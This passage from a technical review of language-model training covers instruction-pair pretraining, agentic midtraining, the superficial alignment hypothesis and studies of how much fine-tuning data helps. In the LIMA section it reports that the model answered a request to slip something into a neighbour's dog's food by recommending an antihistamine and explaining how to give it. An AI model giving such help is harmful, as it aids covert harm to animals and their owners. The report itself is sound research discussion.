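They got the pairs by rewriting ordinary pretraining documents. They collected about 21.5 million questions and requests from sources such as chat logs, search engines and forums, and turned about 18 million of them into templates with blanks for the specific subject. For each document, their software looked for six templates that could be answered from the text. A 3-billion-parameter model filled in the blanks and picked out passages for the answer, and at least 80% of each answer had to be copied from the document. Another model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and they discarded any pair that scored below 4. On average, about three pairs per document went into the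 training data.

They trained 1.8-billion-parameter models from scratch on either the original documents or the same number of tokens of pairs. They did this with two collections, making four passes over one of about 23 billion tokens and one pass over another of about 300 billion.

| Test | 23 billion: documents | 23 billion: pairs | 300 billion: documents | 300 billion: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
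| MixEval, standard (%) | 17.8 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 33.0 |
| MixEval, hard (%) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 17.1 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101 (out of 10) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

MixEval draws on academic benchmarks, and MT-Bench-101 uses more open-ended requests. In head-to-head comparisons on AlpacaEval, a set of realistic user requests, a judge model preferred the model trained on pairs 73.6% of the time with the smaller collection and 63.6% with the larger one. Training on pairs also beat other methods of rewriting documents, the best of which scored 27.1 on standard MixEval.

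These tests favour a model that has already been trained to answer questions. The model trained on documents was tested straight after pretraining, without the SFT it would normally get, and a modest SFT set might have closed some of the gap. Patel and colleagues looked through the responses and found that all the models could answer in a reasonable format, which weakens this objection but doesn't remove it. They also concede that ordinary pretraining would probably be better for predicting raw text.

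The two methods use different amounts of computing power even when they train on the same number of tokens. A post-trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the examples used to train the smaller models in the pipeline. Running that pipeline takes computing power on top of the training itself, and it means that an existing chat model helped determine which parts of each document the new model was trained on.

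Still, a model trained this way and then released would have an SFT share of zero, even though every token it learned from belonged to an instruction or its answer. The answers would mostly be text that people had written for the web, as in ordinary pretraining.

### Moving agent training out of SFT

In October 2026, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at Nvidia proposed a less extreme change. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* argues that developers should teach coding agents more in midtraining so that SFT can stay short. Pretraining sequences are usually too short to hold a whole software project, and pretraining data contains almost no agent transcripts. Very long SFT can reduce what the model later gains from RL. Meta gave a similar reason for cutting the SFT data for Llama 4.

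The midtraining mix consists mostly of material that programmers produced while working, such as code changes, project files and error logs. Repeated pretraining data makes up 20% of the mix, and agent transcripts make up 10%. The longest run used 500 billion tokens, about 50 billion of which came from the transcripts.

Nvidia treated these transcripts much as it would in SFT. It used a chat template, which Ai2 kept out of midtraining, and computed the loss only on what the assistant wrote. When Singhal and colleagues also trained the model to predict the output of its tools, its later score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, fell from 37.8 to 27.5. The main differences from SFT are that the transcripts are mixed with other data and that Nvidia saved its best ones for the SFT stage.

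To measure the effect of midtraining, models with and without it received the same 100 billion tokens of SFT. For the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised scores from 60.7 to 64.5 on SWE-bench Verified and from 55.8 to 62.8 on a multilingual version. Results for the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super were more mixed. After 280 billion tokens, its score on DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks, rose from 11.7 to 15.7, but two of the other four scores fell slightly. Each comparison is a single run, and differences of one or two points may be noise.

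Most of the benefit seems to come from the transcripts. A shorter experiment used 100 billion tokens for midtraining. Lightning scored 59.7 on SWE-bench Verified without midtraining, 60.5 with midtraining but no transcripts, and 63.5 with the full mix. The difference was larger on average across six programs for running the agent, where the scores were 48.1, 49.9 and 59.8 in the same order.

It is less clear whether this lets a developer shorten SFT. In the same experiment, the midtrained model scored 57.9 on SWE-bench Verified after only 33 billion tokens of SFT, a little below the 59.7 that the other model reached with 100 billion. On the multilingual test it scored 56.8, slightly above the other model's 55.9. Midtraining plus a third of the SFT therefore roughly matched full SFT, but it replaced 67 billion SFT tokens with 100 billion midtraining tokens.

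Singhal and colleagues didn't test using the midtraining tokens for more SFT instead, and they ran RL only once, briefly, on the smaller model. Their experiments therefore show that the extra stage helps, but the argument that this learning belongs in midtraining rather than SFT still relies mostly on earlier work about long SFT and RL. They plan to move reasoning and chat data into midtraining as well. If other developers do the same, published SFT sets could get smaller even as models train on more instruction data.

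### One algorithm for all the stages

Another proposal from the same month would remove the boundaries altogether. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, point out that pretraining, midtraining and SFT already use the same loss and differ mainly in their data. They show that some forms of RL fit the same pattern. For a batch of token sequences $z$, their loss is

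$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \sum_{t} w_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch outside the prompts, and $w_t$ is the weight on each token. Setting every weight to 1 gives the pretraining loss, and changing the weights on the prompt to 0 gives the SFT loss.

For RL, the model's incorrect attempts at a problem get a weight of 0, and each correct attempt gets a weight of 1 divided by the fraction of attempts that were correct. If one attempt in four is correct, its tokens get a weight of 4. RL then amounts to imitating the model's own correct attempts, though the RL method used for Olmo 3 also makes the failed attempts less likely. Preference tuning doesn't fit this scheme as well, because it makes the worse response less likely and the weights here can't be negative.

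If all the data is trained with the same loss, a developer only has to choose how much of each kind to use at each point in training. The usual sequence of stages is one case of this, where the mix switches abruptly from one kind of data to the next.

Song and colleagues tested a more gradual version on a 124-million-parameter model, using 20 billion tokens of pretraining text and 510 million tokens of midtraining data that included worked solutions to reasoning puzzles. They trained the staged version on the text, then on the midtraining data, and then with RL. In the unified version, they introduced the midtraining data towards the end of pretraining and kept using it throughout RL. The unified version solved more puzzles for the same total compute and was more likely to get at least one of 16 attempts right.

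That comparison uses the best settings found for each approach, on a very small model and on puzzles that a program can check. It has no separate SFT stage, so it doesn't test whether a model would learn to chat or refuse requests as reliably if a developer spread examples of both throughout training.

A developer who adopted this method would have no SFT stage to measure. The closest substitute for the SFT share would be a record of how many instruction tokens the model was trained on and when.

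## Why can a small fine-tuning set change behaviour so much?

Llama 2's fine-tuning data was at most about 0.01% the size of its pretraining data, yet it turned a text predictor into an assistant. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published by a group from Meta and several universities two months before Llama 2's release, proposed an explanation called the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use with people. A base model would then need very little fine-tuning, because it would only have to learn to respond in the style of an assistant.

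### The LIMA experiment

If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough. Zhou and colleagues built one with 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts ranged widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

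They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, Llama 2's predecessor, on this set for 15 epochs, with no preference tuning or RL. They then chose a version from between the fifth and tenth epochs by checking responses to 50 held-out prompts. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. The workers rated LIMA's response as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset.

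A follow-up experiment on conversation is probably better evidence for the hypothesis than the comparisons with other chatbots, because it added only 30 dialogues, which are very unlikely to teach a model to converse from nothing. None of the original 1,000 examples had more than one exchange, and LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three turns in 6 of 10 test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added the 30 longer dialogues and trained again. The proportion of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

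Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its responses, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality and style, while keeping their number at 2,000, raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

Refusals were less reliable. LIMA's fine-tuning set had 13 examples of declining a harmful request in whole or in part. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

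Nearly all of this evidence consists of judgements about which response somebody preferred. Such judgements are a reasonable test of a chatbot, but they depend in large part on style, so they are a poor test of whether fine-tuning changes anything else.

### A prompt instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got similar behaviour without changing the model. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question. The prompt contains a general description of a good assistant and three example exchanges, and the base model continues the pattern.

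OpenAI models scored responses to 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. The Llama 2 7B base model averaged 2.90 with a plain template and no examples. With URIAL it averaged 4.33, slightly below the 4.47 of Meta's own chat version. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, above the 4.44 of Mistral's own fine-tuned version.

Lin and colleagues also examined where a chat model and its base model differ. They had the Llama 2 chat model answer the questions. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. On average, the base model ranked 77.7% of the chat model's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

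This doesn't mean that the two models would write 78% of the same text, because the base model was always given the chat model's opening words. A base model that has just read "Thank you for asking! The" can predict fairly well what comes next, but producing that opening unprompted is harder. A count of changed tokens also treats all tokens alike, although a "sorry" at the start of a response can determine whether the user gets any help.

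A broader test was less favourable to URIAL. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine base models using URIAL with the developers' own chat versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The base model with URIAL had the lower average in all nine pairs. For Llama 3 70B, it scored 6.40 and the chat version scored 8.74.

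Follow-up questions caused much of the gap. With URIAL, OpenAI's GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on the first turn but only 5.04 on the second, while the finished GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. URIAL's examples contain one exchange each, as LIMA's did. Extending them to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the 7.73 that Meta's chat version scored.

Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's success came from decoding settings, the rules by which software picks a token from the model's probabilities. With Lin and colleagues' settings, one Mistral base model scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. This partly supports the hypothesis, because the base model could answer fairly well without fine-tuning or demonstrations. But it did so only under favourable settings, whereas the fine-tuned version did well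 under all the settings tested. Fine-tuning seems to have made an existing ability much more dependable, which is a large part of fine-tuning's value to users.

Lin and colleagues didn't recommend their method for everything. They said that coding, mathematics and work as an agent might still require training.

### Style settles early, maths keeps improving

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) focused their objection to the hypothesis on mathematics. They divided it into three claims: that all knowledge comes from pretraining, that post-training changes style without adding abilities, and that a few examples are enough to reach a model's best performance on a task. They then fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of increasing size for school maths (GSM8K), questions that need two facts in sequence,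 coding and instruction following. They scored the models on benchmarks for each task instead of asking a judge which response was better.

Accuracy $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on maths, the fitted values are $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by about 1.09. On coding, $b$ is 23.43 and a doubling multiplies the same model's accuracy by only 1.03, so the claim about a few examples is much closer to true for coding.

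GPT-4o's labels for the errors in each wrong answer showed what the extra examples were improving. The training data used a fixed layout, a chain of smaller questions and answers followed by the final result. After 100 examples, the models had largely learned this layout and formatting errors had levelled off. Reasoning errors continued to fall with 1,000 examples and with the full set.

They also trained two copies of Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples each, one on the LIMA set and one on GSM8K maths problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right on the GSM8K test and the maths copy got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, given the judging prompt from the LIMA experiment, chose the LIMA copy's response in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%. The chattier presentation evidently outweighed the wrong answers. On the two-fact questions, however, GPT-4o favoured the copy trained for the task, which was also the more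 accurate one.

The claim about knowledge is easier to refute. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events that happened after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, then fine-tuned copies of the model on them. One copy was the base model, and another had already been trained on 2,700 questions unrelated to the new events (1,800 that needed one fact and 900 that needed two). The table gives accuracy on questions that require knowing the event and one more fact, such as who is the father of the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023.

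| Starting model | Without the event (%) | Fine-tuned on the event (%) | Event given in the prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Trained on one- and two-fact questions | 27 | 55 | 71 |

Fine-tuning on the events added a similar amount of knowledge to both copies (25 and 28 points). The earlier training made a clearer difference when the event was in the prompt, with a gain of 44 points compared with 22. It may have helped the model use facts in the prompt more than store them. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

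Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is at best "an over-simplification". Their curves rule out the claim that a few examples are always enough, but they don't show whether the later examples taught a new ability. Fine-tuning that raises a base model's success rate on a type of problem from one attempt in five to three in five would produce the same rising curve as fine-tuning that teaches the method from scratch.

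### Retraining only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a chat model's behaviour is style. A language model's main layers turn the text so far, $x_t$, into a list of numbers, $f(x_t)$. One last matrix $W$, the output layer, turns that list into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze the base model's main layers and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to its output layer:

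$$\text{scores}_t = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\, f_{\text{base}}(x_t)$$

Chen and colleagues adjusted $\Delta W$ until the resulting probabilities were as close as possible to the chat model's on the same text. The altered model processes the text exactly as the base model does and differs only in how it converts the result into words. They classed whatever chat-model behaviour this recovers as superficial.

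| Llama 2 version | School maths correct (%) | Harmful responses (%) | Truthful and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7 | 66 | 34 |
| 7B base, new output layer | 14.0 | 0 | 66 |
| 7B chat | 23.0 | 0 | 68 |
| 13B base | 6.6 | 80 | 23 |
| 13B base, new output layer | 22.6 | 0 | 55 |
| 13B chat | 32.4 | 0 | 71 |

On average, the new layer recovered the whole safety gain but only about 58% of the maths gain. On Mistral 7B, it cut harmful responses from 92% to 12%, close to the chat version's 6%, but recovered only a quarter of the maths gain.

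One maths problem asks for the total price of some pastries. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and got the right price for each item (\$204, \$160 and \$330), but added them up to \$894. The chat model followed the same steps and got the correct total, \$694. For the first digit of the total, the base model's first choice was 8 and the chat model's was 6. A count like the one by Lin and colleagues would record this as a single changed token, even though it determines whether the answer is right.

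The safety experiment shows that a base model already represents an openly harmful request differently enough for a simple change to trigger a refusal. It provides little evidence about borderline requests, where the right response depends on what the user is trying to do. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the layer on different questions from the same benchmarks. The harmful-response test consists entirely of harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

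Fine-tuning on a small set of general examples didn't by itself reduce harmful responses. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the LIMA data, its rate of harmful responses was 84%, higher than the base model's 66%. With URIAL, whose prompt includes an example about a morally sensitive request, the rate was 7%. Both methods use little data, so the content of the examples matters as well as the amount.

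### Measuring adaptation in bits

By this point, researchers were using "superficial" to mean at least three things: needing few examples, needing only a prompt, and needing changes to only a few parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring all three in bits.

A task $T$, in their definition, consists of a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K, the inputs are maths problems and the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

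$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from scratch would presumably be very long, because it has to handle ordinary English as well as arithmetic. A program that can read a model's weights $\theta$ might be much shorter. The minimum length of the first program is the task's complexity, $C(T_\delta)$, and that of the second is its conditional complexity, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many useful tasks, $C(T_\delta)$ is high but $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low when $\theta$ comes from a pretrained model.

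A fine-tuning set becomes such a program in the following way. Storing the fine-tuned weights would be wasteful, since a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up 14 gigabytes. The program instead contains the examples and repeats the fine-tuning. To save space, Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress the examples with the model itself, using arithmetic coding, which needs few bits for text that the model finds predictable:

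$$\text{bits} \approx -\sum_t \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This is the pretraining loss with logarithms in base 2. When the program runs, it decompresses the examples one batch at a time, training the model on each batch before decompressing the next. It then uses the trained model to answer the test questions. The program's length is the size of the compressed data plus the Python script, not counting Python itself or its standard machine-learning libraries.

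Suppose a model can encode text at an average of 2 bits per token. LIMA's 750,000 tokens would then take up 1.5 million bits, or about 190 kilobytes. Fine-tuning may change all 65 billion of LLaMA's parameters, but anyone with the original weights, those 190 kilobytes and the training script could reproduce the changes.

A prompt becomes a program in much the same way, except that the program decompresses the prompt and places it before each question. For methods that train a small set of extra weights, the program stores those weights directly.

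Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried all these methods on SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, mostly using checkpoints from the end of the first pretraining stage. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. Most of that length is the script, which takes 3,704 bits for the prompting methods and 2,832 for fine-tuning on a subset of the data, so at most about 1,500 bits remain for the examples. Prompts generally made the shortest programs, so this figure shouldn't be read as the size of a fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning on a subset did best at medium lengths, and the longest programs consisted of extra weights.

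The next few points cost far more. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, and even the longest programs did not do much better.

This gives Vergara-Browne and colleagues an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. Whether a small dataset is enough depends on the target score, and a model that is easy to bring to 72% can be hard to bring to 90%. The rising curves are then compatible with the hypothesis, provided that it isn't taken to cover the highest scores. Chen and colleagues counted only changes to the output layer as superficial, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason for this restriction. On Olmo 3 7B, training only that layer gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives.

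They also found that the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and one of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the scores. On this account, post-training shortens the program needed to reach high scores that pretraining already made possible.

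The size of that drop is uncertain, partly because Ai2 and Hugging Face had already trained the finished models on data for both GSM8K and IFEval during post-training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge this and added translation and a language-inference task to separate the effects. If the pretrained models in this comparison also came from the end of the first stage, part of the drop is due to midtraining, which for Olmo 3 included instructions, reasoning traces and a lot of maths.

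All the lengths are also upper bounds, because no general procedure can find the shortest program and a shorter one may always exist. SmolLM3 shows how loose these bounds can be. Its pretrained version reached its best maths score only with a program of 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the entire model. But the whole maths training set compresses to about 30 million bits, and a program that stored the set and repeated the same training run should do equally well. By that estimate, post-training still shortened the program about 3,000-fold, rather than the 5 million-fold calculated from the raw figures.

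The hypothesis requires tasks to be complex without the model, but nobody has a good way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$ for school maths. This number is very plausibly enormous, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues have to assume that it is. They also decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial.

### Does little data mean little learning?

The original weights, the training script and the examples together determine the fine-tuned model, so the examples can't add more information than they contain. By the rough estimate above, a thousand examples contain at most a few hundred kilobytes.

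That is only an upper limit, and a model can need far less. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K while letting only 13 numbers (26 bytes) change. Its score rose from 76% to 91% with RL and to 83% with SFT. They suggest that SFT pushes a model to reproduce every detail of an example, including wording that doesn't affect the answer, whereas the only information it gets from RL is which attempts succeeded. Much of the information in an SFT set may therefore be irrelevant to the task. Training still took three passes through thousands of problems, so a model can train on a lot of data but need to retain very little of it.

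The result is less dramatic than the title suggests, because Alibaba had already instruction-tuned the model. Before the 13-parameter training, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K under a different test set-up, so some of the rise from 76% may just be a better fit to the answer format. Format is less likely to explain the gains on harder tests. Across six maths benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1, while training every parameter raised it to 55.2.

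Small datasets can also take a lot of work to build. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 817 maths problems with worked solutions and reached 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They chose the 817 from tens of millions of candidates, looking for problems that even strong reasoning models often got wrong. Neither the number of examples nor the length of a program accounts for the work of that search. The starting model mattered just as much. The same approach on a model from the older Qwen1.5 generation scored 34.4 points lower on a MATH test, which fits the view that the examples draw on knowledge from earlier training. But the Qwen2.5 model had already been instruction-tuned, so that knowledge may not all have come from pretraining.

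Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in important ways even if the model learns little information from it. Whether a model refuses a dangerous request may depend on a few hundred bits, and those bits affect every conversation in which a user makes such a request.

There is good evidence that pretraining leaves a model in a state from which a small amount of well-chosen information brings large gains on many tasks, though often not the highest scores available. For models released since about 2025, "pretraining" here has to include midtraining, which uses a good deal of instruction data. The strongest version of the hypothesis, that fine-tuning adds only style and a thousand examples exhaust its benefits, is wrong because fine-tuning can add facts, and accuracy in maths keeps rising with more examples long after the format has settled.

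Even the weaker version probably understates how much pretraining affects a model's behaviour. Under the original hypothesis, a model's knowledge comes from pretraining and its manner from alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that received identical post-training after different pretraining. A model pretrained with extra text about well-behaved AI had a misalignment rate of 9%, compared with 34% for a model trained on the ordinary mix. Surprisingly, a model given extra text about misaligned AI also had a lower rate than the ordinary one, so the models weren't simply imitating what they had read. If the result holds up, two developers could use the same fine-tuning set on different pretrained models and get assistants that behave quite differently.

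## When does more fine-tuning data help?

Maths accuracy kept rising with more examples in the experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, but a developer could also put the same effort into a bigger model or more pretraining. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, compared these options for translation and summarization. They pretrained models of 1 to 16 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on as many as 25 million examples, and fitted a formula for the loss on test data:

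$$\hat{L}(X, D_f) = A \cdot \frac{1}{X^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{D_f^{\beta}} + E$$

$D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $X$ is a second quantity, such as the number of parameters or pretraining tokens, and each choice of $X$ has its own fit. $E$ is the loss that would remain however much of either a developer added, and $A$ sets the scale. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly the loss falls as $X$ and $D_f$ increase, respectively. The table gives their values for fine-tuning that updates every parameter.

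| Task | Model size ($\alpha$) | Pretraining data ($\alpha$) | Fine-tuning data ($\beta$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| English–Chinese translation | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Summarization in four languages | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.087 |

For English–German, doubling the model's size removes about 30% of the loss above $E$. Doubling the pretraining data removes about 14%, and doubling the fine-tuning data about 10%. A developer would need roughly 11 times as much fine-tuning data to match the effect of doubling the model's size.

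Doubling the pretraining data takes far more tokens than doubling the fine-tuning data, though. For English–Chinese, going from 1 million to 2 million fine-tuning examples adds at most 512 million tokens and removes about 9% of the reducible loss. Doubling the pretraining data to 206 billion tokens adds 103 billion and removes about 11%. Fine-tuning data therefore reduces the loss far more per token, although translated sentence pairs are harder to get than ordinary web text.

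The benefit of more data also depends on the training method. LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. With LoRA, $\beta$ for English–Chinese falls from 0.14 to 0.025, so doubling the fine-tuning data removes less than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained on at most 283 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards, and they caution that the formula may not hold for more open-ended tasks. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen3 models on four business datasets from areas such as leasing and security. Tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the loss in every experiment on models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The size of the gain depended mostly on the dataset, so a curve fitted to one task does not reliably predict the gain on another.

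### New problems or more responses

Developers can enlarge a set of reasoning examples by adding new problems or by adding more responses to the same problems. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia tried both in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, with responses written by DeepSeek-R1. The first four datasets had one response per prompt, so they grew only through new maths and coding problems. The largest had about 383,000 prompts, averaging nearly six responses each.

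Adding 16,000 maths examples between the third and fourth datasets raised the score on the 2025 AIME by 2 points. The last step kept roughly the same prompts but nearly doubled the responses per prompt, which raised the score from 41.3 to 49.3. This step added about a million examples, so the gain per example was much smaller.

To compare the two kinds of growth, Liu and colleagues fitted average accuracy $z$ to the number of prompts $x$ and the number of responses per prompt $y$:

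$$z = a \log_2 x + b \log_2 y + c$$

They found a weight of $a = 4.831$ for prompts and $b = 2.635$ for responses, and concluded that new prompts probably matter more. The fit is very close ($R^2 = 0.989$), but it uses only seven datasets, and the later ones increased both prompts and responses at once. Before fitting, they rescaled each variable by how much it varied across the datasets, so the two weights don't compare a doubling of prompts with a doubling of responses. Their advice to collect new problems while they are available, then generate more responses, is still sensible.

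Much of the advantage of a larger SFT set disappeared after RL. The models trained on the fifth and seventh datasets were 6.6 points apart on the 2024 AIME after SFT, but only 1.6 points apart after RL on maths problems. The larger set didn't lower the final score, a risk that worried Meta when it pruned the SFT data for Llama 4. But if a developer plans a long RL stage, extra SFT data will probably help less than the scores before RL suggest.

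### Software agents

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, report a much steeper rise. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on transcripts of two stronger models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, fixing software issues. Its solve rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.2% to 57.8% with up to 60,000 training samples, flattening after about 48,000. The number of steps it needed per problem also fell, from about 115 with fewer training samples to about 94. The 6.2% is listed for a different agent program, which may account for part of the rise in solve rate.

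The 60,000 samples probably include repeats of the same transcripts. Song and colleagues list 12,567 transcripts after filtering and trained for five epochs, which comes to about 63,000 samples, counting repeats. If they counted repeats, the curve shows the effect of training longer on one fixed set, and it flattened near the end of the fourth epoch. It would not show what 60,000 different transcripts could do.

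The choice of transcripts also made a difference. The stronger models tried each issue 3 to 12 times, and Song and colleagues dropped the issues on which every attempt had the same result. Because they trained only on successful attempts, this filter in practice removed the issues that the stronger models always solved. The solve rate was 57.8% with the filter and 54.2% without it, a difference of 18 problems out of 500. This supports removing easy examples, as Meta did for Llama 4, though a gap that small could partly be chance.

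### Repeating a small set

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) directly compared repeating examples with adding new ones. They fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on reasoning examples from Ai2's own SFT data. In the main comparison, every version received 51,200 weight updates, each on one example. One version was trained on 51,200 examples once each, and others were trained on fewer examples, repeated more often. The table shows their results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

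| Training | Responses finished (%) | Correct, all responses (%) | Correct, finished responses only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 examples, 1 epoch | 30.8 | 13.3 | 43.0 |
| 12,800 examples, 4 epochs | 61.6 | 28.2 | 45.7 |
| 3,200 examples, 16 epochs | 98.6 | 40.0 | 40.6 |

These figures come from an appendix. The main results for the first and last rows are 11.5% and 34.0% correct, a similar gap.

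The model trained on 3,200 examples for 16 epochs scored three times as high as the model trained on 51,200 examples for one epoch, mainly because it finished more of its responses. The score is the share of responses finished multiplied by the accuracy of those responses, and the accuracy barely differed. The model trained for one epoch usually kept reasoning until it hit the 30,000-token limit without giving an answer, although none of its training examples was longer than 10,000 tokens. If it had finished 98.6% of its responses with the same 43.0% accuracy, it would have scored about 42%.

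That calculation assumes that the unfinished questions were no harder than the finished ones. They probably were harder, since hard questions tend to need longer reasoning, so repetition may also have improved the reasoning. Still, most of the gap seems to come from learning to finish answers.

Another experiment suggests that the examples' content mattered less than one might expect. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained the model on reasoning traces that ended in wrong answers, again for 16 epochs, it scored 29.3% on GPQA, compared with 23.4% after training on traces that ended in correct answers. They suggest that the wrong traces came from harder problems, which may be more useful for training.

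Repeating the training data stopped helping at about the point where the model had memorized its training responses. Averaged over GPQA and two years of AIME, Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 17.2% after one epoch to 38.5% after 16. By then it could predict 98% of the tokens in its training responses, and training for 128 epochs did not raise accuracy further. Kopiczko and colleagues recommend using memorization as a signal to stop. Training for too many epochs can lower accuracy. The smaller Qwen3 4B peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128.

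All these comparisons fix the number of updates, so a larger dataset gets fewer passes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also tests a larger dataset without reducing the number of passes. With Qwen3-14B, 2,500 examples for eight epochs beat 20,000 examples for one, but 20,000 examples for eight epochs did better than either. (All three runs had the same number of updates, because the last used eight times as many examples per update.) Liu and colleagues also trained on each dataset until accuracy stopped rising, typically at the fifth or sixth epoch, which is probably why more data kept helping them. A developer who can run enough passes should want both repetition and variety.

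Repetition was less useful for the business tasks. O'Neill and colleagues found that after about two epochs, loss on unseen examples got worse, output quality didn't improve, and general instruction-following declined. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss but didn't raise this two-epoch limit. In the reasoning experiments, loss on unseen examples also rose, yet benchmark scores improved, so this loss is a poor guide to when to stop training for long reasoning. Repetition may have helped less on the business tasks because they had no problem with unfinished responses that extra epochs could fix.

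The effect of repetition varies by subject in pretraining too. According to *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), repeated maths text can largely replace new maths text, but with encyclopedia text the loss rises sharply beyond two repeats. This may be because the same methods recur across maths problems, whereas most facts in an encyclopedia article appear in few other places.

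### A cost that appears later

Repeating fine-tuning data can cause harm that appears only when the model is trained again. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B-Base on its own correct solutions to maths problems. One version was trained on 4,480 solutions once each, another on 579 solutions about eight times each, and a third on the same 579 problems equally often but with a new solution each time. All three solved about 95% of the test problems.

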